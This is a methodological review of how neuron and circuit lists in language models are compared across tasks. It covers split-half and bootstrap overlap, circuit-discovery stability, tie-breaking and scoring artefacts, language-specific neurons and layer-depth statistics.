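Every list in the comparison must be based on the same number of prompts. A common mistake would be to compare the overlap between the full agreement and capitals lists with the split-half overlap for agreement. Lists based on half as many prompts are noisier, so they overlap less. In the model with normally distributed scores, if two half-data lists for a task share 28 neurons, two full-data lists for that task would share about 69. If two tasks had partly separate circuits and their full-data lists shared only 35 neurons, a researcher who compared 35 with 28 instead of 69 would wrongly conclude that the tasks overlap as much as noise allows.

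Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one division of the prompts. But a thousand splits of 200 prompts still use only those 200 prompts, so the variation between splits understates the uncertainty about R.

### Why bootstrap samples agree too well

The bootstrap avoids halving the data. The researcher draws n prompts with replacement from the original n, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The researcher makes a neuron list from this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps 100 times, and averages the overlap between pairs of lists.

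Each bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the original prompts, and any two samples share about 40 per cent of the original prompts. More fundamentally, all the samples come from one batch of prompts. A neuron that scored too high in that batch by chance will tend to score too high in every bootstrap sample, so the error will look like a reproducible result.

The same model can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If the noise from the choice of prompts is as large as the spread of true scores, two lists of 500 from fresh batches would share about 28 neurons, while two bootstrap lists from one batch would share about 69. If every neuron had the same true score, so that the ranking was pure noise, fresh lists would share about half a neuron on average, while bootstrap lists would still share about 28.

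Bootstrapping makes circuits look more separate than they are, because it inflates the overlap within each task but not between tasks. Resampled lists for one task share the chance effects of its prompts, while two tasks with different prompts don't. In the example with equal noise and signal, two tasks with identical circuits would share only about 10 neurons between their bootstrap lists, against 69 within each task. R would be about 0.14, although its true value is 1. Bootstrapping can still reveal instability. If a task's bootstrap lists disagree, lists from fresh prompts should agree no better.

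### How stable circuit-finding methods are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this kind of instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The models did three standard tasks: choosing a verb form, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The paper used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components and averages the gradient over several points between the altered prompt and the original.

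They first measured how much a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the average when they measured the effects exactly, and it often exceeded the average when they used basic attribution patching. If the standard deviation equals the average, a score averaged over 100 prompts has an uncertainty of 10 per cent, which is enough to reorder many connections with nearly equal scores.

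Méloux and colleagues then built circuits from 100 bootstrap samples per task and model. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. For the two Llama models, the overlap was 0.66 and 0.69 on verb agreement, but only 0.33 to 0.42 on the other tasks. For GPT-2 small, it was 1.00 on verb agreement, but the circuit for that task had only one connection under most settings. Many of the Llama circuits were also very small, with fewer than ten connections on the names task, so replacing one connection could lower the overlap considerably.

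Circuits built from newly generated datasets had a higher average overlap than the bootstrap circuits, 0.79, and circuits built from paraphrased prompts had 0.80, though the average for paraphrases leaves out verb agreement. Bootstrap samples share prompts, so their circuits should have overlapped more, not less. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands changes in the prompts better than sampling noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because a new dataset also introduces sampling noise. The datasets probably differed in other ways too. On the names task, the circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15 per cent with new datasets. The two overlaps therefore don't show how bootstrap samples compare with fresh samples of the same kind.

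Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight combinations of task and model, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets this standard. The standard is sensible for describing a single circuit, but a claim that two tasks use separate circuits can hold with less stability. Two 500-neuron lists for the same task with a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 share about 333 neurons. If lists for different tasks share 25, noise is a poor explanation for the difference.

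### New prompts, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes with new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt.

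Better scoring can reduce resampling variance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the altered prompt to the original. Wu and colleagues proposed CEAP, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.9 in the second, where it is 0.5. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × 1.25 = 1.25. CEAP gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is closer to the activation's actual contribution. They proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output, and that EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

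CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on four models by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the six pairs of resulting circuits. The samples share few prompts, so the comparison is closer to a split-half test than to a bootstrap. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Part of the instability therefore came from the scoring method rather than the network.

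Variance from rephrasing was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A researcher who used one group for "task A" and the other for "task B" would find high split-half overlap within each task and a clear separation between them, even though both tasks are verb agreement.

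Random splitting can't detect this, because each half contains the same mixture of templates. Splitting by template as well makes it possible to test whether two tasks overlap less than one task does with itself across wordings. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different, redundant algorithms for different templates. The overlaps alone don't establish that, because different connections could carry out the same computation.

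Their experiments with sparse models, in which most weights are zero, also show why the ratio of within-task to cross-task overlap is useful. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of one task overlapped more, but circuits for different tasks did too, to a comparable extent. The increase within a task therefore does not by itself show that the templates had begun to share an algorithm.

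Wu and colleagues consider variance across samples largely harmless. They score a circuit's error as |1 − c/m|, where m is how much the full model's output changes between the original and altered prompts, and c is the change the circuit produces. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.21, the error is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. The extreme errors came mostly from prompts where m was close to zero.

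### Keeping only what is stable

Researchers can try to filter out unstable items with stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) developed in *Stability Selection* for choosing variables in statistical models. The researcher draws half of the data at random, makes a list from it, and repeats this many times. The final list contains only the items that appear in more than a chosen fraction of the lists. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) gives the usual settings as 100 repetitions and a fraction between 0.6 and 0.9.

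Meinshausen and Bühlmann demonstrated stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements for 4,088 genes. They scrambled the data for all but six genes, so that only those six could have a real relationship with vitamin production. In a standard analysis, three of the six stood out from the scrambled genes. At least four stood out with stability selection, and all six did with extra randomisation.

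They also derived a limit on errors. If each half-sample yields q items on average from a pool of N, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2c − 1) × N).

For lists of 500 from 458,752 neurons, this limit is 2.7 false selections at c = 0.6 and 0.7 at c = 0.9. The proof assumes that all irrelevant items are equally likely to enter a list, which is doubtful in a network where some neurons score high on almost any text. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a version that uses both halves of every split, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that this version's error limits don't need the assumption. Using both halves also provides a split-half overlap for every split.

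Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied a bootstrap filter to circuits, keeping a connection only if a confidence interval around its average score lay clearly on one side of zero. They found that 9.1 per cent of connections in GPT-2 on the names task, and 6.5 per cent in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. These sign changes can remove an item from the pool in any study that keeps only positive scores, as Han and colleagues did.

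The filter improved scores on a measure that rewards a circuit for recovering performance in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data. It worsened scores in four of the six on another measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour. The nominal 95 per cent interval is also too narrow, because Nikankin and colleagues divided the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by the square root of the number of samples, when that standard deviation already measures the uncertainty of the score. With their ten samples, the interval covers only about 46 per cent. With 1,000 samples it would be ten times narrower still, and almost every connection could pass the filter.

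Filtering can also remove most of the evidence that two tasks share neurons. Suppose each task has 20 neurons of its own, which enter its lists with probability 0.95, and the tasks share another 400, which enter with probability 0.3. A strict filter keeps mostly each task's own 20, so the two filtered lists will have almost nothing in common. Two unfiltered lists would share 36 neurons if they came from different tasks and 54 if they came from the same task, giving an R of 0.67.

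*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), offers a way around this, because their method records which items it is unsure about. It randomly deletes examples from the dataset, extracts a circuit, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component or connection is "in" if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits, and "out" if it is absent from more than that fraction. Otherwise the method abstains. Anani and colleagues proved that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, an "in" or "out" decision won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

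r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the probability of deleting each example.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits had 58 per cent fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits on the names task and 75 per cent fewer on the years task, but matched their accuracy. In an image classifier, they reached 95 per cent accuracy with 34 per cent of the channels, compared with 83 per cent accuracy with 70 per cent of the channels.

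The standard settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Raising r to 59 at the same τ would mean deleting about 99 per cent of the examples in every run. A split-half test makes a much larger change by replacing every prompt, but it provides no proven guarantee. A stable score can also be wrong, since a biased scoring rule can select the same wrong neurons every time.

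The abstentions are the most useful part when comparing tasks. A neuron that is "in" for agreement and "out" for capitals is evidence that the tasks differ. If the method instead abstains on that neuron for capitals, the neuron may well belong to both tasks.

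## How can the scoring and ranking rule make lists look separate?

A split-half test can't reveal a fault in the rule that turns activations into a list, because both halves go through the same rule. The rule may break ties arbitrarily, keep only one of several near-identical neurons, measure something other than what the researcher intends, or favour neurons that respond to only one task. Any of these can change the overlap between two lists even if the network stays the same.

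### Ties at the cutoff

Some scores are counts, such as the number of connections in a circuit that pass through an attention head. Many units can then tie for the last places on the list, and the software may pick from them in numerical order or at random.

Suppose a list of 500 has 200 neurons with clearly high scores, and 3,000 neurons tie for the other 300 places. If the software breaks ties in numerical order, two lists made from the same scores are identical. If it breaks them at random, the lists share the 200 high-scoring neurons and about 300²/3,000 = 30 others, so the Jaccard overlap falls from 1.00 to 0.30. Ties can also inflate overlap. Suppose two tasks have completely different top 200s, but the same 3,000 neurons tie in both. Breaking ties in numerical order then gives the two lists 300 neurons in common, an overlap of 0.43.

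Sheng and Fu (2026) found inflated overlap of this kind in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, given a proof of p and a proof of q, the model should write the command that proves "p and q". Each task required one logical rule or a combination of several.

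They compared an ordinary (dense) model with a sparse one, trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. They extracted circuits for the same tasks from both models and asked whether the circuits matched. This compares two models rather than two tasks, but the lists raise the same problems. For each model, they counted the circuit connections passing through each of the 1,024 attention heads and listed the ten heads with the most. They also grouped the connections by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by whether those components also belonged to the circuits for simpler tasks, and listed the top ten groups. The table gives the average Jaccard overlaps between the two models, for proof steps that both models got right and for near misses.

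| Top-ten lists compared | Correct steps | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties in numerical order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Connection groups, uniform random baseline | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Connection groups, score-weighted random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |

On correct steps, the two models shared about eight of their top ten heads when ties were broken in numerical order, but only about half a head on average when ties were broken at random. The circuits and the scores were the same in both cases. A significance test would not have exposed the problem, because the observed overlap of 0.666 was far above the 0.20 for random lists drawn from the heads that appeared in any top ten (p < 0.001). The overlap exceeded chance largely because ties were broken by head number.

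Another warning sign is that Sheng and Fu found head overlaps from 0.53 to 0.95 between models of equal sparsity trained from different random seeds, again with ties broken in numerical order. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so separately trained networks have little reason to use heads with the same numbers, and an overlap of 0.95 is implausibly high.

In this study the artefact was overlap, not separation. The low figure isn't evidence of separation either, because the scores didn't determine which heads belonged in the top ten. If most of a list comes from a random choice among tied heads, two lists made from the same model's scores could also have little in common.

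To avoid this problem, Sheng and Fu scored individual weights with a method similar to EAP-IG and added up the scores for each head. No ties occurred at the cutoff. The dense and sparse models' lists shared one head in total across all nine tasks, an average overlap of 0.0058, compared with 0.0053 for random lists. The new scores did contain information about the models, because zeroing the 10,000 highest-scoring weights did more damage than zeroing matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases. This check therefore supports the view that the two models rely on different heads, which the tied counts could not do.

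Whether the connection groups overlap more than expected depends on the baseline. On correct steps, their overlap was slightly above the uniform baseline (p = 0.04) but not significantly different from the score-weighted one (p = 0.32). At three other levels of sparsity, it exceeded the score-weighted baseline, for example by 0.326 to 0.186 when half the weights were zero. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random choices from the available groups gave overlaps almost as high, 0.75 to 0.77, which implies that only about a dozen groups were available.

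Sheng and Fu recommend that every study of circuits report:

- which kind of circuit it extracted, with the extraction rule and the cutoff
- the scoring rule and the rule for ties
- the random baseline
- whether the two parts of a head that decide where it attends (the query and the key) count as one unit or two
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or connections
- any negative controls.

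For neuron lists, a researcher can count how many neurons tie at the cutoff. If more than a few do, the researcher can move the cutoff to a gap in the scores, so that the list includes all the tied neurons or none of them. Otherwise, the researcher can break the ties at random many times and average the overlap, both within each task and between tasks. Attribution scores seldom tie exactly, but ties are common with counts, with neurons that never activate, and with methods that give most neurons a score of exactly zero.

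### Neurons that duplicate one another

A sparse probe gives most neurons a score of zero. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. Each neuron's importance score is the size of its weight in the classifier. To get a short list, researchers often add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero.

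Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation x, and the best prediction is 2x. The probe can give them weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. All three make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty of 2. Now suppose neuron 1's activation is 2 per cent higher than neuron 2's in one batch of prompts. Neuron 1 can make the same prediction alone with a weight of 1.96, which gives the smallest L1 penalty, so the list contains neuron 1 and not neuron 2. In another batch, neuron 2's activation may be slightly higher, and the list then contains neuron 2 and not neuron 1. The two lists have nothing in common, although the neurons carry the same information. A penalty on the squared weights would avoid this, because it is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 4 for weights of 2 and 0.

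The effect grows with the number of duplicates. If a task's information sits in 50 groups of ten near-identical neurons and the probe picks one from each group, two lists of 50 share five neurons on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05.

When the choice between duplicates is random, split-half overlap is low too, so the researcher gets a warning. The researcher gets no such warning if the small difference between duplicates is consistent. For example, neuron 1 might be 2 per cent more active than neuron 2 on every batch of agreement prompts, and 2 per cent less active on every batch of capitals prompts. With enough data, this difference makes each task's list perfectly reproducible and the two lists disjoint.

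Different ranking methods treat duplicates differently, and researchers have known for years that the methods disagree. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three of them on multilingual BERT, an early language model. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in a word's representation at a given layer, not activations inside an MLP block. They ranked these for grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. The methods were:

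- Linear, which ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian, which builds the list one neuron at a time, always adding the one that most improves a probabilistic classifier.
- Probeless, which uses no classifier. It averages each neuron's activation for each value of the attribute, such as singular and plural, and ranks neurons by the difference between the averages.

Whether two languages appeared to use the same neurons for grammatical number depended on the ranking method. With the Probeless ranking, the lists of 100 neurons for number in Spanish and in French shared 70, while two random lists of 100 from 768 neurons would share about 13. The Gaussian ranking rarely gave such consistent lists across languages. Duplicate neurons may be part of the reason. Probeless scores each neuron on its own, so it gives two duplicates the same rank, while a method that adds one neuron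 at a time gains little from a second copy. The methods still agreed to some extent. In every combination, the lists from all three had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance.

Antverg and Belinkov also showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how good its neuron ranking is. They tested each classifier on neurons from every ranking, plus reversed and random rankings. In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian classifier, for instance, could score well by memorising which words had which label.

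A researcher can test for duplicates by running the model on a common set of texts and measuring how strongly each neuron in one list correlates with its closest match in the other. If most neurons have a near-duplicate in the other list, the fair comparison is between groups of correlated neurons. Repeating the analysis with a score that rates each neuron individually also helps.

### Scores that measure different things

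Importance can mean that a neuron is very active, that it carries information about the task, or that the output depends on it. Antverg and Belinkov distinguished encoded information, which a probe can read from the activations, from information the model uses. The Probeless ranking was not the best for probing, but modifying its top-ranked neurons affected the model's predictions more than modifying those ranked highest by the other two methods.

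In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared scores of these kinds in current models. They scored individual rows of the attention and MLP weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million rows. Three of the scores were simple statistics: the average size of a row's weights, that size multiplied by the typical size of its inputs (a score called Wanda), and the row's average activation. Two were attribution methods: integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path as EAP-IG does, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output backwards from layer to layer.

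In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlations among the statistics were between 0.71 and 0.88, and the two attribution methods correlated at 0.65. But every correlation between a statistic and an attribution method was negative, from −0.30 to −0.58, so rows that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. In Qwen3 8B, the correlations between statistics and attribution methods ranged from 0.04 to −0.43.

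Eswar and colleagues then used each method to select 30 per cent of the rows. For attention rows in the Llama model, the LRP selection had a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 with the integrated gradients selection, 0.17 with a random selection, and 0.008 with the selection based on average activation. If a researcher scored one task by LRP and another by average activation, the lists would overlap far less than random lists, whatever the tasks were. This can easily happen by accident when someone compares the "language neurons" from one paper with the "reasoning neurons" from another.

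Eswar and colleagues tested the scores by zeroing the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked as least important. They measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In the Llama model, perplexity rose to 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with LRP, but to about 140,000 with average activation and 360,000 with Wanda. Average activation and Wanda had given low ranks to rows that were crucial to the model's predictions.

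Yet the misleading rankings, from average activation and Wanda, were the most reproducible. Rankings from 8 text samples and from 128 had a correlation of 0.994 for average activation and 0.9998 for Wanda, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP.

Part of an attribution score's success can come from choosing the right layers. Scores from the attribution methods tended to be highest in early and middle layers, while the weight-based scores rose towards the last layers, so the choice of score can also change how deep in the model a task appears to be. In a control experiment at the unimportant end of the ranking, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows but took as many from each layer as the real method had. For integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 with the random rows and 98 with the method's own, so its choice of rows within layers mattered. For LRP, the random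 rows did less damage than the method's own (459 against 830), so its advantage over the simple statistics at this end of the ranking came from its choice of layers rather than rows.

Even changing how a neuron's activity is measured can produce a nearly new list. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that indicate when a model is about to give a false answer to a medical question. In each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked the 11,008 or 14,336 neurons of a single layer by how well each one separated false answers from correct ones. They used two measures of activity. The raw measure was the output of the neuron's nonlinear function. The other estimated how much the neuron added to the residual stream, as a share of the size of the MLP block's output.

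Both lists came from the same model, layer, questions and ranking criterion, but their top 50 neurons had only one to four in common, depending on the model. The top 500 shared between 45 and 70, about three to four times as many as expected by chance. If the lists had come from two tasks, they would have looked like strong evidence for separate circuits. Li and Subramani likewise found that two scoring methods can disagree more than two tasks do.

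Both measures worked about equally well for detecting false answers. Vankadaru and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where chance is 0.5. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86, and switching measures changed these by about 0.005 at most.

Random neurons predicted almost as well as the selected ones, which had an advantage only in small sets, mainly below 50. By about 300 neurons the advantage had disappeared, and 500 random neurons scored between 0.76 and 0.86. The information was spread so widely across the layer that almost any few hundred neurons contained it. A list of 500 neurons that predicts well is therefore weak evidence that those neurons are special, and two such lists can differ almost completely without belonging to separate circuits. Sparse probes also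 suggested that the information was widely spread, since they kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons instead of a handful.

The neurons that best predicted false answers also weren't useful for preventing them. Changing the activations of selected neurons shifted the models' outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the difference was not statistically significant. Vankadaru and colleagues tested only interventions in a single layer, so other kinds of intervention might work better.

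These results suggest that, before comparing tasks, researchers should use the same score to produce the lists for both tasks and use ablation to confirm that the score finds neurons the model needs. They should also make two lists for one task with two reasonable scores. If these overlap no more than the lists for different tasks do, the comparison between tasks depends too heavily on the choice of score. For a probe, the selected neurons should outperform random sets of the same size.

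### Scores that reward exclusivity

Some scores, such as the activation shares that Armstrong and colleagues used, favour neurons that respond to only one task. With two tasks, such a score rules out any overlap. Suppose the score for agreement is a neuron's average activation on agreement prompts divided by its total for agreement and capitals, with all activations positive. The score for capitals is then 1 minus the score for agreement, so the top 500 neurons for one task are the bottom 500 for the other. The overlap is zero for any network and any pair of tasks. A simple way to test such a rule is to treat two halves of the agreement prompts as separate tasks, and with this score the overlap would still be zero.

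The best-known score of this type is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced to find neurons specific to particular languages. For each neuron, LAPE uses the fraction of tokens in language k on which the activation is above zero, p_k. It divides these fractions by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculates the entropy:

q_k = p_k / Σp_j

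LAPE = −Σ q_k × ln(q_k).

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one language and highest when it is equally active in all of them. Three invented neurons show how this works:

| Active in English | Active in Spanish | Active in Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 40% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 40% | 40% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.10 |

The method keeps the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then assigns each one to every language in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold. The neuron in the last row has the highest possible entropy for three languages (ln 3 = 1.10), so it can't enter any list, even if processing all three depends on it. The low overlap between lists is largely a result of discarding neurons that are similarly active across languages, so it can't show that languages have mostly separate neurons.

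The lists can still overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the Swedish and Danish lists shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each list. Languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Hindi, had longer lists that overlapped very little with those of Latin-script languages.

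Differences in overlap between language pairs are informative, because the rule treats all languages alike. But the amount of overlap also depends on which languages the study includes. A neuron equally active in Swedish and Danish, and in no other language, has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. With 21 languages the maximum is ln 21 = 3.04, so the neuron looks highly specific. In a study of only Swedish and Danish, 0.69 would be the maximum, and the same neuron would rank last.

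LAPE is better suited to finding neurons that control which language a model writes in. Gurgurov and colleagues zeroed the neurons for a question's language and boosted those for another language. When they did this with the top 5 per cent of neurons, Llama answered in the boosted language 55 per cent of the time.

Another selection rule finds sharing that LAPE misses. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares each neuron's full distribution of activations, including negative values, across languages. It selects neurons whose distributions divide the languages into two clearly different groups, and links each neuron to the languages in the smaller group. In Llama 3.1 8B, with seven languages, 93 per cent of the neurons linked to Chinese were also linked to at least one other language, most often Japanese.

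Interventions supported this result. Replacing the activations of the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the model's prediction error (negative log-likelihood) on Chinese text by only 0.01, while replacing those of LAPE's Chinese neurons raised it by 0.33. Replacing those of the 232 neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The neurons that mattered most for Chinese were therefore mostly shared. This rule also selects neurons by differences between languages, so it leaves out neurons that behave alike in all seven.

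Researchers sometimes remove shared neurons from a list outright. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, wanted to find neurons that respond to a culture rather than to its language. They studied six cultures, each paired with one language, in four models. They used LAPE on Wikipedia articles to list each language's neurons, then applied the same entropy formula to cultural material, including proverbs, poetry and statements about values, to list each culture's neurons. They removed each language's neurons from the list for its culture and called the remainder "pure" culture neurons. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons remained.

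The pure culture neurons don't overlap with the language neurons only because Namazifard and Galke removed the 43.3 per cent of culture neurons that did. All the language lists together contain about 1 per cent of a model's neurons, so by chance fewer than 1 per cent of culture neurons would be on the matching language list. The actual overlap was more than forty times that, which is strong evidence that culture and language share neurons.

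The remaining neurons may still be language neurons. If every culture neuron were a language neuron, but the Wikipedia list contained only 43 per cent of them, the other 57 per cent would still look like pure culture neurons. One could test this by making a second language list from new, non-cultural texts and removing the first list's neurons from it. If about 57 per cent of the second list also remained, separate culture neurons would not be needed to explain the culture result.

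In ablations on Llama 3.1 8B, Namazifard and Galke found that zeroing the pure culture neurons had 76 per cent of the effect of zeroing all the culture neurons. The damage fell mainly on texts from the matching culture, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so the pure culture neurons do matter for those texts. But if some Persian-language neurons were left in the pure culture set, zeroing them would also mainly damage Persian texts, so these ablations can't separate culture from language. Separating them would require texts about different cultures in a single language.

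They also found no neuron common to the pure lists of all six cultures, and took this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the entropy score makes a neuron shared by all six cultures very unlikely to appear in these lists, even if one exists. A neuron equally active for all six has the highest possible entropy, and the method keeps only the lowest 1 per cent.

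## When does a difference in layer depth mean anything?

The agreement and capitals lists differed in depth as well as membership, with median layers of 14 and 22. Researchers report two kinds of depth difference. The neurons selected for two tasks may lie in different layers, or a probe or intervention may score highest at a different layer for each task. Both kinds can appear even when the tasks use the network in the same way. The first is affected by how the size of the scores varies from layer to layer, and the second is affected by how clearly one layer stands out from its neighbours.

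### Score scale and the cutoff

Importance scores aren't automatically comparable between layers. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its values tend to get larger with depth. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the deepest layers' small contribution to the resulting growth in variance.

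Small differences in the scale of scores between layers have large effects on a top-k list. Suppose the scores in every layer of a 32-layer model are normally distributed around zero, with a spread 20 per cent larger in layers 17 to 32. A single cutoff that selects the top 500 neurons in the whole network then takes about 440 from those layers, and the median selected neuron is in about layer 23. If a second task's scores have the larger spread in layers 1 to 16 instead, its median is in about layer 10, so the two tasks differ by 13 layers because of scale alone.

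Whether the difference in scale is an artefact depends on the score. An attribution score estimates a change in the output, so a larger spread in late layers may mean that some late neurons really matter more. Even then, the list makes a modest difference look like near-total concentration. Activation sizes and probe weights have no such common unit. Eswar and colleagues found that the choice of score also affects how deep a task appears to be.

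Using a separate cutoff for each layer keeps differences in score scale between layers from affecting the result, but it also hides real differences in depth. If every layer supplies 15 or 16 neurons, the median neuron is in the middle of the network for every task. A compromise is to divide each score by the typical size of scores in its layer, measured on unrelated tasks, and then apply one cutoff to all layers. If two tasks differ in median depth only when raw scores are used, the difference probably reflects score scale.

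Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured sparsity at every layer as the fraction of numbers in the residual stream between −0.01 and 0.01. If the numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 in an early layer and 0.5 in a late one, this fraction falls from 16 per cent to under 2 per cent only because the scale changed. Comparing benchmarks within one layer avoids this problem.

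### Depth and overlap as one finding

Since lists from different layers can't overlap, a study that reports both low overlap and different depths may be reporting one fact twice.

The layer counts set an upper limit on overlap. If layer l supplies a_l neurons to one list and b_l to the other, the lists can share at most

Σ min(a_l, b_l)

neurons. Suppose most agreement neurons are in layers 10 to 18, most capitals neurons are in layers 18 to 26, and this sum comes to 100. The lists then share 25 of a possible 100 neurons, not 25 of a possible 500. To claim low overlap as a second finding, a researcher has to show it in the layers that both tasks use, by comparison with the layer-matched baseline and with two lists for the same task. Separate neurons don't need separate depths, either: the domains that Han and colleagues studied share the same layers.

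### Counting prompts and tasks instead of neurons

Testing a depth gap as if the 500 neurons in each list were 500 independent observations can overstate its significance. If the neurons in each list have a standard deviation of 8 layers, this test gives the difference in average depth a standard error of 8 × √(2/500), or about 0.5 layers. A gap of eight layers would then be about 16 standard errors, and even a gap of one layer would be on the edge of significance.

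This calculation assumes the neurons are independent, but all their scores come from the same prompts, and changing the prompts can raise or lower every score in a layer at once. Suppose new prompts typically shift a list's average depth by 3 layers. The standard error of the difference is then 3 × √2 = 4.2 layers, so a gap of eight layers is 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for significance. Longer lists wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the prompts.

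A claim about abilities, such as recall and reasoning, needs several tasks for each ability. Prompts from one task share a topic, a style and a format, so a thousand of them are still one example of the ability. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) demonstrated the difference between having many prompts and having many tasks by using a meaningless division. They split 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, alphabetically into two groups of eight, and trained a probe to identify a question's group from a model's activations.

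The probe scored 0.80 (guessing gives about 0.5) when it had trained on other questions from the same subjects, and a test that treated the questions as independent gave p = 0.0001. Its score fell to 0.57 on subjects it had not trained on, and a test that shuffled the labels of whole subjects gave p = 0.23.

When tasks are the unit of analysis, a study with only a few tasks can establish little. Four tasks can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a shuffling test with two tasks per ability can't give a p-value below 1/3. With five tasks per ability, there are 126 possible splits, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

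### Peaks on a flat curve

The second kind of depth claim compares peak layers. If several layers do about equally well, noise decides which of them comes first. Suppose n layers are equally good and have independent noise. Each is equally likely to be the peak, and the peaks of two identical tasks are, on average,

(n² − 1)/(3n)

layers apart. For 12 layers this is 143/36, or about 4 layers. The two peaks coincide only 8 per cent of the time and are at least eight layers apart 14 per cent of the time. A gap would have to reach ten layers to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

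Scores in neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, but this barely reduces the average gap. If the 12 layers form four blocks of three and each block shares its noise, the average gap is still 3.75 layers. Noise can also produce a gap when the curve isn't perfectly flat. An accuracy of 85 per cent on 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so layers that differ by a point or two can be hard to rank.

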